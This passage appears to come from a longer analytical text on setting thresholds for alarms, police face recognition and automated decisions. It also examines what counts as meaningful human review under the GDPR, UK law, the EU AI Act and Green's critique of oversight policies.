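### Sleep experts who did not want a slider

Some users would rather not set a threshold. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) studied eight professionals who examine overnight recordings for arousals, brief disturbances of sleep that help doctors diagnose sleep disorders. An AI marked possible arousals, and the professionals could accept or delete its marks.

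Kraft and colleagues had set a low threshold because they assumed experts would easily remove false marks but might overlook a missing one. Four of the eight experts wanted a higher threshold, three thought it was right and one wanted it lower. One who wanted it higher would rather add a few missed arousals by hand than delete many false ones. Yet six of the eight opposed a slider that would have let them change the threshold themselves.

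The results suggest that the threshold was indeed too low for the way the experts worked. Kraft and colleagues compared the AI's and the experts' marks with a consensus of human scorers, which contained 76 arousals for part of the recordings. In that part, the AI alone found 73 of them but also made 137 false marks. Working alone, the eight experts on average found 51 and made 56 false marks. When they checked their work with the AI's help, they found 64 but made 91 false marks. They rarely deleted anything and could not reliably tell the AI's good suggestions from its bad ones.

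The designers had assumed that users would filter out the false alarms, but users mostly didn't. This finding holds only if the consensus is right. When Kraft and colleagues instead used the clinical scoring the AI was trained on as the standard, the AI's help clearly improved the experts' accuracy.

The vote against the slider is weak evidence of what professionals want, because there were only eight participants. It may also be compatible with intensive care staff wanting individual limits. A nurse has a medical reason to treat two patients differently, while a sleep expert with a slider would be adjusting the software for all recordings, with little evidence about what each position does.

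### The case for user control

User control is valuable when the user knows something the designer doesn't, such as a patient's lung disease or the number of nurses on duty. It can also help people work better with a system. Botzer and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Lawrence, Goodwin and Fildes in which people made forecasts with software, and some could choose the forecasting model and how it displayed information. Those who could choose were more satisfied but no more accurate overall, because some picked poor models. But those who picked accurate models did better than people who were assigned the same models. Choosing may have helped them understand the model, or they may have been better forecasters.

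A further argument is that people may refuse to use a system they can't change. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) paid people for accurate forecasts and let them choose between their own judgement and an algorithm that was imperfect but better than they were. People were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. How much they could modify the forecasts made little difference, so they seemed to want some control but not necessarily a lot.

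Those participants changed individual forecasts, which is closer to overriding a machine than to setting its threshold. The finding may not tell us whether a nurse would trust a monitor more if its limits could be moved by a few beats per minute. But if it does carry over, designers can gain most of the acceptance by letting users adjust thresholds within a narrow range, which does little damage.

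In the factory example, small departures from the best threshold add few errors. With the better tester (d′ = 2), the best threshold leads to 112 errors per 1,000 items. Moving it by a quarter of a standard deviation in either direction raises errors only to 116 or 117, while moving it all the way to the midpoint raises them to 159. A designer who knows roughly where the best threshold lies can therefore let users choose within a range around it.

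### Presets, defaults and feedback

Kraft and colleagues suggest replacing a free slider with two or three presets that experts have checked. If presets are half a standard deviation apart, a user whose best threshold lies between two of them can always choose one within a quarter of a standard deviation of it. Presets also let a designer use data from many users, which solves part of the problem that Meyer and Sheridan describe. A hospital with thousands of past patients can find out how an alarm limit of 88% oxygen saturation works for people with lung disease, but one nurse can't. But someone still has to choose the right preset and change it when the patient's condition changes.

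Defaults matter most when users don't set their own thresholds. If staff leave the heart-rate limits unchanged for half of their patients, the default is in effect the hospital's policy for that half. Changing the defaults may not be enough to relieve alarm fatigue, the tendency of staff to become desensitised by too many alarms. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* describes a pilot project in a transplant and heart unit, where the hospital switched off alerts for several kinds of irregular heartbeat, lowered the volume of less urgent alarms and trained the nurses. As the title indicates, these measures did not relieve alarm fatigue enough.

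Feedback can improve the choices people do make. Before a business switches presets, the fraud filter Radar shows it a preview, which spares it years of trial and error. Botzer and colleagues' results suggest that such a display should include the share of alarms that would be true, at least where events are not rare. They also suggest that percentages alone will not make people take account of costs.

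One solution would be to ask users, such as nurses or factory managers, how many additional false alarms they would accept to catch one more true event. The system could then calculate the threshold from their answer, the base rate and its own sensitivity, leaving the value judgement to the person. None of the experiments here tested such a design, and people may find the question hard to answer consistently.

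Staff may also resist a system that sets thresholds for them. In the German survey, most respondents thought AI-suggested alarm limits would reduce false alarms, but they disagreed about whether patients would be safer. Nurses worried more than doctors about losing skills and control. Dietvorst and colleagues' finding suggests that staff might accept the proposed limits more readily if they could adjust them slightly, but no trial has tested this in a hospital.

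Some kinds of monitoring can work without an alarm threshold. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes a group at Carnegie Mellon University that checks up to five million health data points a day for outbreaks and reporting errors. The group's earlier alert systems produced tens of thousands of alerts a day. When the alerts were uninteresting, reviewers could not tell whether nothing was happening or the thresholds were wrong, and they went back to browsing the data by hand. The group then built a system that ranks data by how unusual they are, so reviewers start at the top and stop when the results no longer seem worth their time.

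In a three-month evaluation, reviewers using the ranked list recorded events 54 times as fast as when they browsed by hand. This doesn't show that ranking beats a well-chosen threshold, and the project had only three reviewers. But ranking does adapt to staff capacity without anyone having to calculate it, since a reviewer with more time can read further down the list. It suits data that can wait until someone is free to look, but a cardiac arrest monitor still needs an alarm threshold.

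## Parameter-setting: police choosing a face-recognition threshold

The threshold in a national face-recognition system affects everyone whose photograph the police hold, whereas a nurse who changes an alarm limit affects one patient and can check on that patient. In the UK, police chiefs raised the face-recognition threshold in 2024 to reduce false matches, then lowered it again within weeks.

### From similarity scores to candidates

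Police use retrospective face recognition after a crime, when they have a picture of an unknown person from a security camera, phone or doorbell. They can compare it with the Police National Database (PND), which holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. The *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, reports about 25,000 searches a month.

The software gives each stored photograph a score for its similarity to the submitted picture and lists the highest-scoring ones as candidates. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes two settings that control this list: the maximum number of candidates and the threshold, which is the lowest score at which a photograph can appear. Without a threshold, the software returns candidates even if the person has never been in custody, but with one it can return none.

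The threshold has to be very strict because each search makes so many comparisons. Suppose that a photograph of the wrong person has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above it. With 20 million stored photographs, the average search produces

20,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 20 false candidates.

If the right person is also on the list, a candidate picked at random is correct less than 5% of the time. If the right person isn't in the database, all 20 candidates are wrong. A stricter threshold, with a false-match rate of one in 100 million, would reduce the average number of false matches to 0.2, but it would also miss the right person more often, especially when the picture is poor.

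### Error rates by sex and ethnicity

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the PND's algorithm, made by Cognitec, on pictures of 401 volunteers. The test database held about 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally among Asian, Black and white women and men. The volunteer's photograph was in the database for 3,513 searches and absent for 3,914. In the table, the hit rate is the share of searches that found the right person when their photograph was in the database. The other columns give the share of searches that returned anyone when the volunteer's photograph was absent.

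| Threshold | Hit rate | False positives, all | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
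| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

News reports often mention that false positives were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women. That ratio comes from the 0.80 row, and a small change in the rate for white women would change it a lot because that rate is so close to zero. At 0.70, the loosest setting, the ratio is only about five, so that setting would look fairest by the ratio alone, even though the gap between the two rates has grown from 10 percentage points to 57.

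The strictest setting, 0.90, also produced a racial disparity. The software falsely matched nobody, but it missed 13% of Black people, 9% of white people and 2% of Asian people.

Separate thresholds for each group could bring the error rates closer together. With a threshold of 0.85 for Black women and 0.75 for white women, the hit rates are 98.0% and 98.9%, and the false-positive rates are 1.2% and 3.2%. But a person or software would have to classify the unknown person by sex and ethnicity before each search, and would sometimes get it wrong.

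A false match directly harms the person whose stored photograph resembles the submitted picture, not the person in that picture, though both usually belong to the same demographic group. The National Physical Laboratory calculated who would be falsely matched if police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black and Asian people would make up 56% of the false top candidates, although they made up about 18% of the arrests in the calculation. With no threshold, they would still make up 37%. The laboratory points out that the mix of people police search for can matter more than the algorithm's bias.

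These rates don't carry over directly to police work. The PND has over 100 times as many photographs as the test database, so there are more chances of a false match, and its mix of groups is probably different. The test pictures were also in focus and generally of good quality, although the lighting was often uneven. In Scotland, where inspectors found many custody photographs too poor to use, only about 2% of police searches gave a match, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*.

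### The threshold goes up and comes down

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the UK's police forces, then ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller, according to NPCC documents described in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. This cut the share of searches returning a potential match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a fall from 14,000 such searches to 3,500.

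Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads and that a "once effective tactic" had become of little use. The NPCC then reversed the change. Wilding and Boffey date the reversal to the month after the order, but Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarises a police inspectorate report, says that the NPCC told chief constables of the increase in November 2024 and lowered the setting later that month.

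Whether the reversal was justified depends on how many of the lost candidates were correct matches. On the laboratory's pictures, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lowered the hit rate by only eight points. If police pictures behaved the same way, most of the 42-point fall would have come from losing false candidates. But true matches score lower when the picture is blurred, so the police may have lost many good leads too. The inspectors found that both false and successful matches fell, and that forces generally couldn't show that face searches had improved their performance. Without a count of correct and incorrect candidates at each setting, nobody can apply the formula for an optimal threshold.

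The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. But the Home Office says that at the police's operational setting, the algorithm found the right person in over 99% of the test searches where that was possible. In the laboratory's results, this corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, the range in which error rates clearly differed between groups. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), from a company that sells face-recognition software, reports that 74% of searches returned at least one possible match in the year to March 2026, and attributes the figure to the inspectorate. If the figure is correct and counts matches as the NPCC did, the system has stayed far from the stricter setting.

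### What the officers' check achieves

Police defend a low threshold on the grounds that a candidate is only a lead. A trained operator compares the faces and passes any apparent match to an investigating officer, who reviews it again and must look for other evidence before acting. The operator can reject a wrong candidate quickly, but missing the right one could leave a violent criminal free. The NPCC's documents recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from PND face searches as of November 2025, though nobody knows how many people the police had questioned after a false match.

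This argument is sound if the checks remove nearly all the false candidates. An officer who rejects 95% of lookalikes will still accept about one in a list of 20. Lookalikes are also harder to reject than random strangers, because the software has picked them out of millions for their resemblance. The officer and the software use the same blurred picture, so the officer's check adds less than it would if their errors were independent. Automation bias may weaken that check further. Evidence of another kind, such as proof that the candidate was in a different city, is a much better check.

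Officers don't always look for such evidence. HMICFRS's November 2026 announcement, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, reports that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a match. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that inspectors found a small number of cases where relying too heavily on a match led to "inappropriate investigative action". In a Home Office survey of 779 PND users, which Biometric Update also describes, roughly a third were wrong or unsure about whether a match counts as legal evidence of identity, which it does not. Only 13% of eligible users answered, so the true share could be higher or lower.

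The checks don't always catch a false match. New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) describes the arrest of Alvi Choudhury, 26, at home in Southampton, after Thames Valley Police's software matched him to footage of a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes. He said he had never been there. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says police held him for nine hours. The group accepts that retrospective searches may have a place, with limits like those on DNA and fingerprints, but it objects to the present algorithm and settings.

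The inspectors could not say for certain whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest. Poor records make this hard to find out. Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their face searches, but LBC reports that only two audited the correct number. Ten audited more, seven had no auditor, two had auditors without access to the database, and 22 sent in incomplete figures or none. The absence of reported wrongful arrests is therefore weak evidence that the checks work.

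### The threshold for live cameras

London's Metropolitan Police also uses live face recognition, in which cameras compare every passing face with a watchlist. A false alert can lead officers to stop someone within seconds, before they can look for other evidence. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime who is suing the force, says officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

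The force based its setting on an earlier test by the National Physical Laboratory (2023) of a different algorithm, made by NEC. Computer Weekly reports that at a threshold of 0.60, about one passer-by in 6,000 would falsely match a watchlist of 10,000 people, and the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups. An imbalance appeared at 0.58 and 0.56. ID Tech Wire reports one false positive at 0.62 and none at 0.64. Its conclusion that 0.64 eliminates any possibility of demographic bias is too strong, because a test with no false positives doesn't prove that the false-positive rate is zero, and the software could still miss people on the watchlist more often in some groups than in others.

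The Metropolitan Police has a minimum threshold of 0.60 and has used 0.64 since July 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. Each algorithm has its own scale, so the lower number does not mean a looser setting than 0.80 on the PND. The rate of false matches per comparison is a better guide. If each face is compared with 10,000 others, one false match per 6,000 faces is one per 60 million comparisons. At that rate, a search of 19 million photographs would produce about 0.3 false candidates on average.

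In 2024–25, 2,067 of the force's 2,077 live alerts were correct, according to POST, Parliament's science research office. Ten false alerts are too few to compare error rates between groups, and the figures don't show how many wanted people walked past undetected.

A police force has a reason to set a stricter threshold for live face recognition than for retrospective searches, because its own officers confront the person matched and quickly learn if the match is wrong. But the strictness is largely the force's choice. Police can lower the threshold without a judge's approval, and national guidance is looser than the Metropolitan Police's setting. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports that about one false positive per 1,000 faces is acceptable under the guidance. Essex Police scanned 353,000 faces in 22 deployments and reported no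 false alerts, where that rate would have allowed about 353.

### Who has authority over the setting

A factory worker who sets a tester's threshold badly scraps good parts or passes faulty ones, and may later discover the mistake. When the NPCC sets the PND's threshold, it determines the results of tens of thousands of searches a month across every force. The people who bear the false matches have no say in the decision and may not even know that a search brought the police to their door. Because error rates differ between groups, the threshold also determines how much of that burden falls on Black and Asian people, which makes this seemingly technical adjustment a decision about fairness as well as accuracy.

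Police also get lopsided feedback, which tempts them to lower the threshold, whereas false alarms tempt the user of a personal alarm to raise it. An investigator notices at once when a search returns no candidates, but the harm from a false candidate falls mostly on someone else. Forces' complaints were real evidence about lost leads, but the NPCC had no comparable reports from people the software had wrongly listed.

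Outside bodies could have represented those people if they had known about the bias. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of it only in the week before its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), and called the delay disappointing. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee local police forces, also criticised the system's "in-built bias" and its safeguards.

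In November 2026 the government set out plans to change who oversees how police set these thresholds. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises a law and an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* adds that this body could pause deployments, and that police would have to show independent evidence that their technology does not discriminate. That evidence would have to cover the threshold police actually use, because the same algorithm can pass at 0.90 and fail at 0.80.

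The Home Office has also bought a replacement algorithm from the company Idemia and now plans to make it available to police in 2027. The Home Office's 2025 summary says police can use the new algorithm "at settings with no significant demographic variation". Someone will still have to choose one of those settings, and keep to it if forces complain again about empty results.

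## "Meaningful human involvement" in data protection law

Police defend a low face-recognition threshold by pointing to the officers who check each possible match. Lenders, employers and ride-hailing platforms make a similar argument about the staff who sign off an algorithm's output. In their case, the human step can also take a decision outside data protection law's special rules for automated decisions.

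### Article 22 and the human step

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Refusals of credit, jobs and benefits are typical examples. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

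Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If software refuses a loan by itself, Article 22 applies. If an employee considers the application along with the software's recommendation and then refuses the loan, Article 22 doesn't apply, although the rest of the GDPR does. If any human step were enough, a bank could avoid Article 22 by paying someone to click "refuse" whenever the software recommended it.

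The EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines in 2018 under which human oversight has to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The UK's regulator, the ICO, took the same view. Data Protection Report (2019) describes the ICO's advice that reviewers should check a recommendation rather than "routinely" apply it. If they routinely agree and can't show that they assessed the cases, the decisions may still count as solely automated.

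A reviewer acting alone needs both the authority to change a decision and the competence to assess it for their involvement to count as meaningful. A trainee may have permission to overturn a refusal without understanding the score behind it, while an experienced underwriter may spot a mistake but need a manager's approval to correct it.

### When the score is the decision

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered a case in which one company ran the algorithm and another carried out the human step. A lender had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When OQ asked how it had reached the score, SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information to lenders, who made the decisions.

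The Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a consumer loan almost every time the applicant had a low score. The Court of Justice reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender could say that its employee made the decision but might be unable to explain the score, while the agency that calculated the score could explain it but would claim to have decided nothing.

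Under the ruling, Article 22 can cover the agency even when an employee at the bank is involved, if that employee mostly follows the score. By the same reasoning, a company that sells suitability scores for job applicants might be making decisions about them. The ruling doesn't make credit scoring unlawful, since the exceptions in Article 22 may still apply.

The court did not say how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly", and a high rate of agreement between scores and decisions is a poor measure of reliance. A bank that checked every applicant's income and debts itself would also refuse most people with low scores, if the scores were reasonably accurate. Measuring the bank's reliance on the score would require knowing how many of those it refused would have been accepted with a better score.

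### The reviewers at Uber and Ola

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already looked more closely at a human step in decision-making, in cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. According to WageIndicator's summary of one ruling, *April 2023*, Uber had deactivated the drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, without personal contact, and they had lost significant income. The drivers wanted to know how Uber had reached its decisions. Uber replied that its staff had reviewed the cases and that the decisions were therefore not solely automated.

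The court examined what the reviews had involved and found that they were only a symbolic act (Eurofound, 2023). It also held that Uber could not use trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain the decisions. It considered each driver's case separately. According to the law firm BDK Advokati, three of the four drivers succeeded, and the fourth had not sufficiently shown that Uber was wrong to reject the request. BDK Advokati concludes that the reviewer must be authorised and competent to change the decision. A reviewer who sees a fraud signal but never hears the driver's explanation might have no way of learning that a closed road caused an apparent detour.

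WageIndicator reports that drivers in the Ola case asked about their "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and how Ola allocated journeys. Across the two companies' cases, the court treated assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, calculating fraud scores and deactivating accounts as automated decisions. A fraud score could therefore be a decision before anyone acted on it. The Court of Justice held much the same for credit scores eight months later.

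These cases concerned access to information. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over a separate complaint about events from 2018 to 2022. According to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, from the EDPB, the board of EU data protection regulators, 171 French drivers had complained. The authority found that Uber had automatically suspended accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently deactivated some for persistently low ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention".

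Uber has appealed. It says its policies include human reviews and a chance to challenge decisions, according to Sterling in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The Greek outlet Newsbeast reports in *Ολλανδία* that Uber denies ever having automated permanent deactivations and considers the fine disproportionate because low ratings led to only 126 deactivations across Europe in 2021. A later review is a weaker defence for temporary suspensions, because a reviewer who reinstates a driver after three days can't restore the work the driver missed.

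### The UK's statutory test

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

Under the new articles, UK organisations may also now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest the outcome, and give them access to human intervention. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

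The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that specify cases in which human involvement does or doesn't count as meaningful. They could use this power to accept quick sign-offs or rule them out.

The test for the intelligence services is much weaker. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, so an opportunity that nobody ever uses could be enough to avoid that classification. Police can set aside the safeguards for certain reasons, such as protecting an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

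The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft of 31 March 2026, gives the most detailed account of the main test. Under the draft, the human reviewer should assess the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, have the discretion and authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. The reviewer should do this for every decision, and the organisation should record how. The table applies the draft to several common arrangements.

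| Arrangement | Meaningful involvement? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An HR manager reviews attendance data before issuing a warning | Yes | The manager makes the decision |
| Staff spot-check one decision in twenty | Not in the other nineteen | Nobody reviews those cases |
| A bank reviews a credit limit only if the customer objects | No | The decision has already taken effect |
| Specialists design the scoring model | No | They finish before any individual case arises |
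| A clerk enters the data | No | The system still makes the decision |

Parameter-setting therefore doesn't normally count as involvement in the individual decision, even though a threshold can affect more people than any reviewer does. The draft makes an exception for simple rules. If a shop decides which payment cards to accept, its software is only applying a human decision. The same would presumably be true if a lender set a minimum age. But if the lender sets a minimum credit score, the software still has to evaluate each applicant, so choosing the cutoff would probably not make the refusals human decisions.

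According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the ICO's consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026 and the final version was due that summer. A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is expected in 2027.

### Candidates marked red

The ICO has applied this test to recruitment software that scores job applicants. *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers said they used the scores only to support decisions, because a hiring manager looked at them and selected candidates. But the ICO's evidence indicated that many decisions were solely automated in practice. Managers facing large numbers of applications often seemed unlikely to look at the answers of low-scoring candidates.

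In the ICO's case study, software marks each job candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every candidate, but concentrates on the green ones, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of red candidates as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button to reject them. A successful candidate in the same round may have had a thorough human review.

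It is therefore misleading to describe a whole hiring process as having a human in the loop. The applicants the software rejects most need a second opinion and are the least likely to get one. The employer also won't find out how good they were, just as a court doesn't learn what a detained defendant would have done on release.

The ICO lets employers either review every candidate properly or admit that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. A token review leaves rejected candidates worse off than either option, because nobody has considered their applications and, if the employer believes that people are making the decisions, it won't offer candidates a way to contest the result.

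### The capacity to oversee

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Where appropriate, those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

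The AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a system, while the GDPR test depends on what happened in a particular decision. An employer could do much of what the AI Act requires by giving its hiring managers a clear display, good training and an override button. If a manager then rejected the red candidates at a glance, Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to those rejections. Conversely, if a clerk carefully decides every case, the decisions might fall outside Article 22 even if the software is too opaque to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act.

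For systems that identify people remotely, such as face recognition, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. The Act's provision on automation bias may achieve little by itself, since training in AI didn't stop doctors from following a language model's wrong suggestions.

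None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI built into regulated products, they will start on 2 August 2028, according to the leasing industry association Leaseurope. The preamble to the amending law, EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for the postponement. The same law relaxes a general duty on AI literacy. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate, and now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy.

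The GDPR hasn't changed so far. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that automation could become the default in employment and credit, and human intervention a formality. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among member states had dropped the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Talks could not begin until the European Parliament had agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

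### Green's objection

The policy scholar Ben Green thinks that rules of this kind wrongly assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policy documents from around the world, all of which make this assumption. Some restrict solely automated decisions, others insist that officials keep their discretion, and others require the human contribution to be meaningful. Green argues that the evidence mostly shows people can't catch these mistakes. They follow bad advice, reject good advice and often make the combined decision worse than the algorithm's own.

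His second objection is that the rules do harm even when everyone follows them. A government agency can adopt a flawed algorithm and answer criticism by saying that an official makes the final decision. The official becomes a moral crumple zone, and the agency avoids the question of whether it should use the algorithm at all.

Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and produce evidence that human reviewers can carry out the proposed oversight effectively. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could reject it.

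Much of the evidence from other fields supports Green's first point. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown, and most judges in the mid-Atlantic study released riskier defendants than the algorithm would have. But the Swedish mammography trial found that radiologists working with AI detected more cancers with less work. Procedures that involve humans can perform well, and Green's proposal would allow those that do.

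The burden may be too heavy for some organisations. Sweden's trial needed more than 100,000 women, and a town council that wants help sorting housing applications can't run anything similar. Officials who decide without an algorithm don't have to prove that they decide well, so a strict rule could preserve a bad human process by blocking a better one that uses an algorithm. Still, people can't take their benefit claim to another government, which is a good reason to demand more evidence from public agencies than from shops.

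### What an effective overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) accept that the evidence is mixed, but think both critics and legislators should first have defined when oversight is effective. They take its main purpose to be reducing risk, and from this derive the four conditions that the 2025 seminar report also uses: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A person can reliably prevent harm only if an available action would prevent it and they know enough to choose that action, can carry it out and want to.

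The conditions are stricter than they sound. An overseer has only a "pseudo-option" if the button doesn't work or the organisation ignores objections by default. Self-control includes the ability to keep paying attention, so if watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the overseer fails this condition through no fault of their own. However, epistemic access requires only enough knowledge to reduce the risk in question.

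The conditions partly answer Green because they help to identify what needs fixing when an overseer fails. The manager in the ICO's case study has the power to advance a red candidate and can open the candidate's answers, but has too many applications and perhaps little wish to read the bad ones. Fewer applications would probably help more than extra training. In other cases, the fix may be to narrow the human task. Sterz and colleagues cite a method in which the machine produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set contains only one answer, the machine decides. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. This made the joint decisions more accurate in some tasks.

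But the conditions don't remove the need for evidence. A person has "enough knowledge to reduce the risk" only if they can tell a harmful output from a harmless one, and Green doubts that people can. A reviewer whose sensitivity (d′) is close to zero lacks epistemic access however much information is on the screen, and only testing can show this.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a position closer to Green's. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) lists mistaken assumptions that organisations make about oversight, such as that a system will hand over control when it meets an unusual case, or that operators have real authority. In 2020 the English exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group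 had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS proposes a "presumption of automation by default". The organisation should oversee the system as if it were acting alone, and not assume that a decision is safe because a person makes it. The guidance does not offer a legal interpretation, so the presumption doesn't turn every recommendation into an Article 22 decision. It also doesn't require proof before adoption, whereas Green would.

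The EDPS also defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. The ICO's test doesn't require any improvement. A judge who reads every file and overrules a risk score on poor grounds has real influence, so the decision would not be solely automated, although it may be worse. Data protection law can therefore establish that a person took part in a decision without establishing that anyone benefited. One argument for keeping the law this way is that people may value being able to explain themselves to someone who can change the outcome, even if that person is no more accurate than the software.

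### Evidence of a genuine review

An organisation that says its reviews are real should be able to show that they are. The simplest evidence to record is how long a reviewer spends on each case. If an application takes two minutes to read and the manager rejected it after five seconds, the manager didn't read it. A longer time is weaker evidence of a real review, since the page may have been open during a phone call. Short reviews can be adequate for skilled work, such as reading mammograms.

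An average review time can obscure the problem that the ICO found. Suppose a manager spends six minutes on each of 20 candidates the software rated green and five seconds on each of 80 it rated red. The average is 76 seconds, even though four out of five candidates got only five seconds. Review times therefore need to be broken down by the software's recommendation.

A log of what the reviewer opened is more informative. It can show whether they looked at the application, a driver's explanation or only the score, and whether they did so before or after deciding. An organisation could also ask reviewers to record a provisional judgement before they see the recommendation. Comparing this with their final decision would show how often the recommendation changed their minds, although the extra step would take time and might make reviewers more careful than usual.

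Override rates are simple to collect but easy to misread, because they depend on how often the machine is wrong, how many of its errors the reviewer catches and how many correct outputs the reviewer wrongly changes. Each reviewer in the next table makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and overrides 2% of the machine's recommendations.

| Reviewer | Machine's errors | Errors caught | Correct outputs wrongly changed | Errors left after review |
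|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a good machine | 20 | 18 | 2 | 4 |
| Catches only obvious errors | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Overrides at random | 100 | 2 | 18 | 116 |

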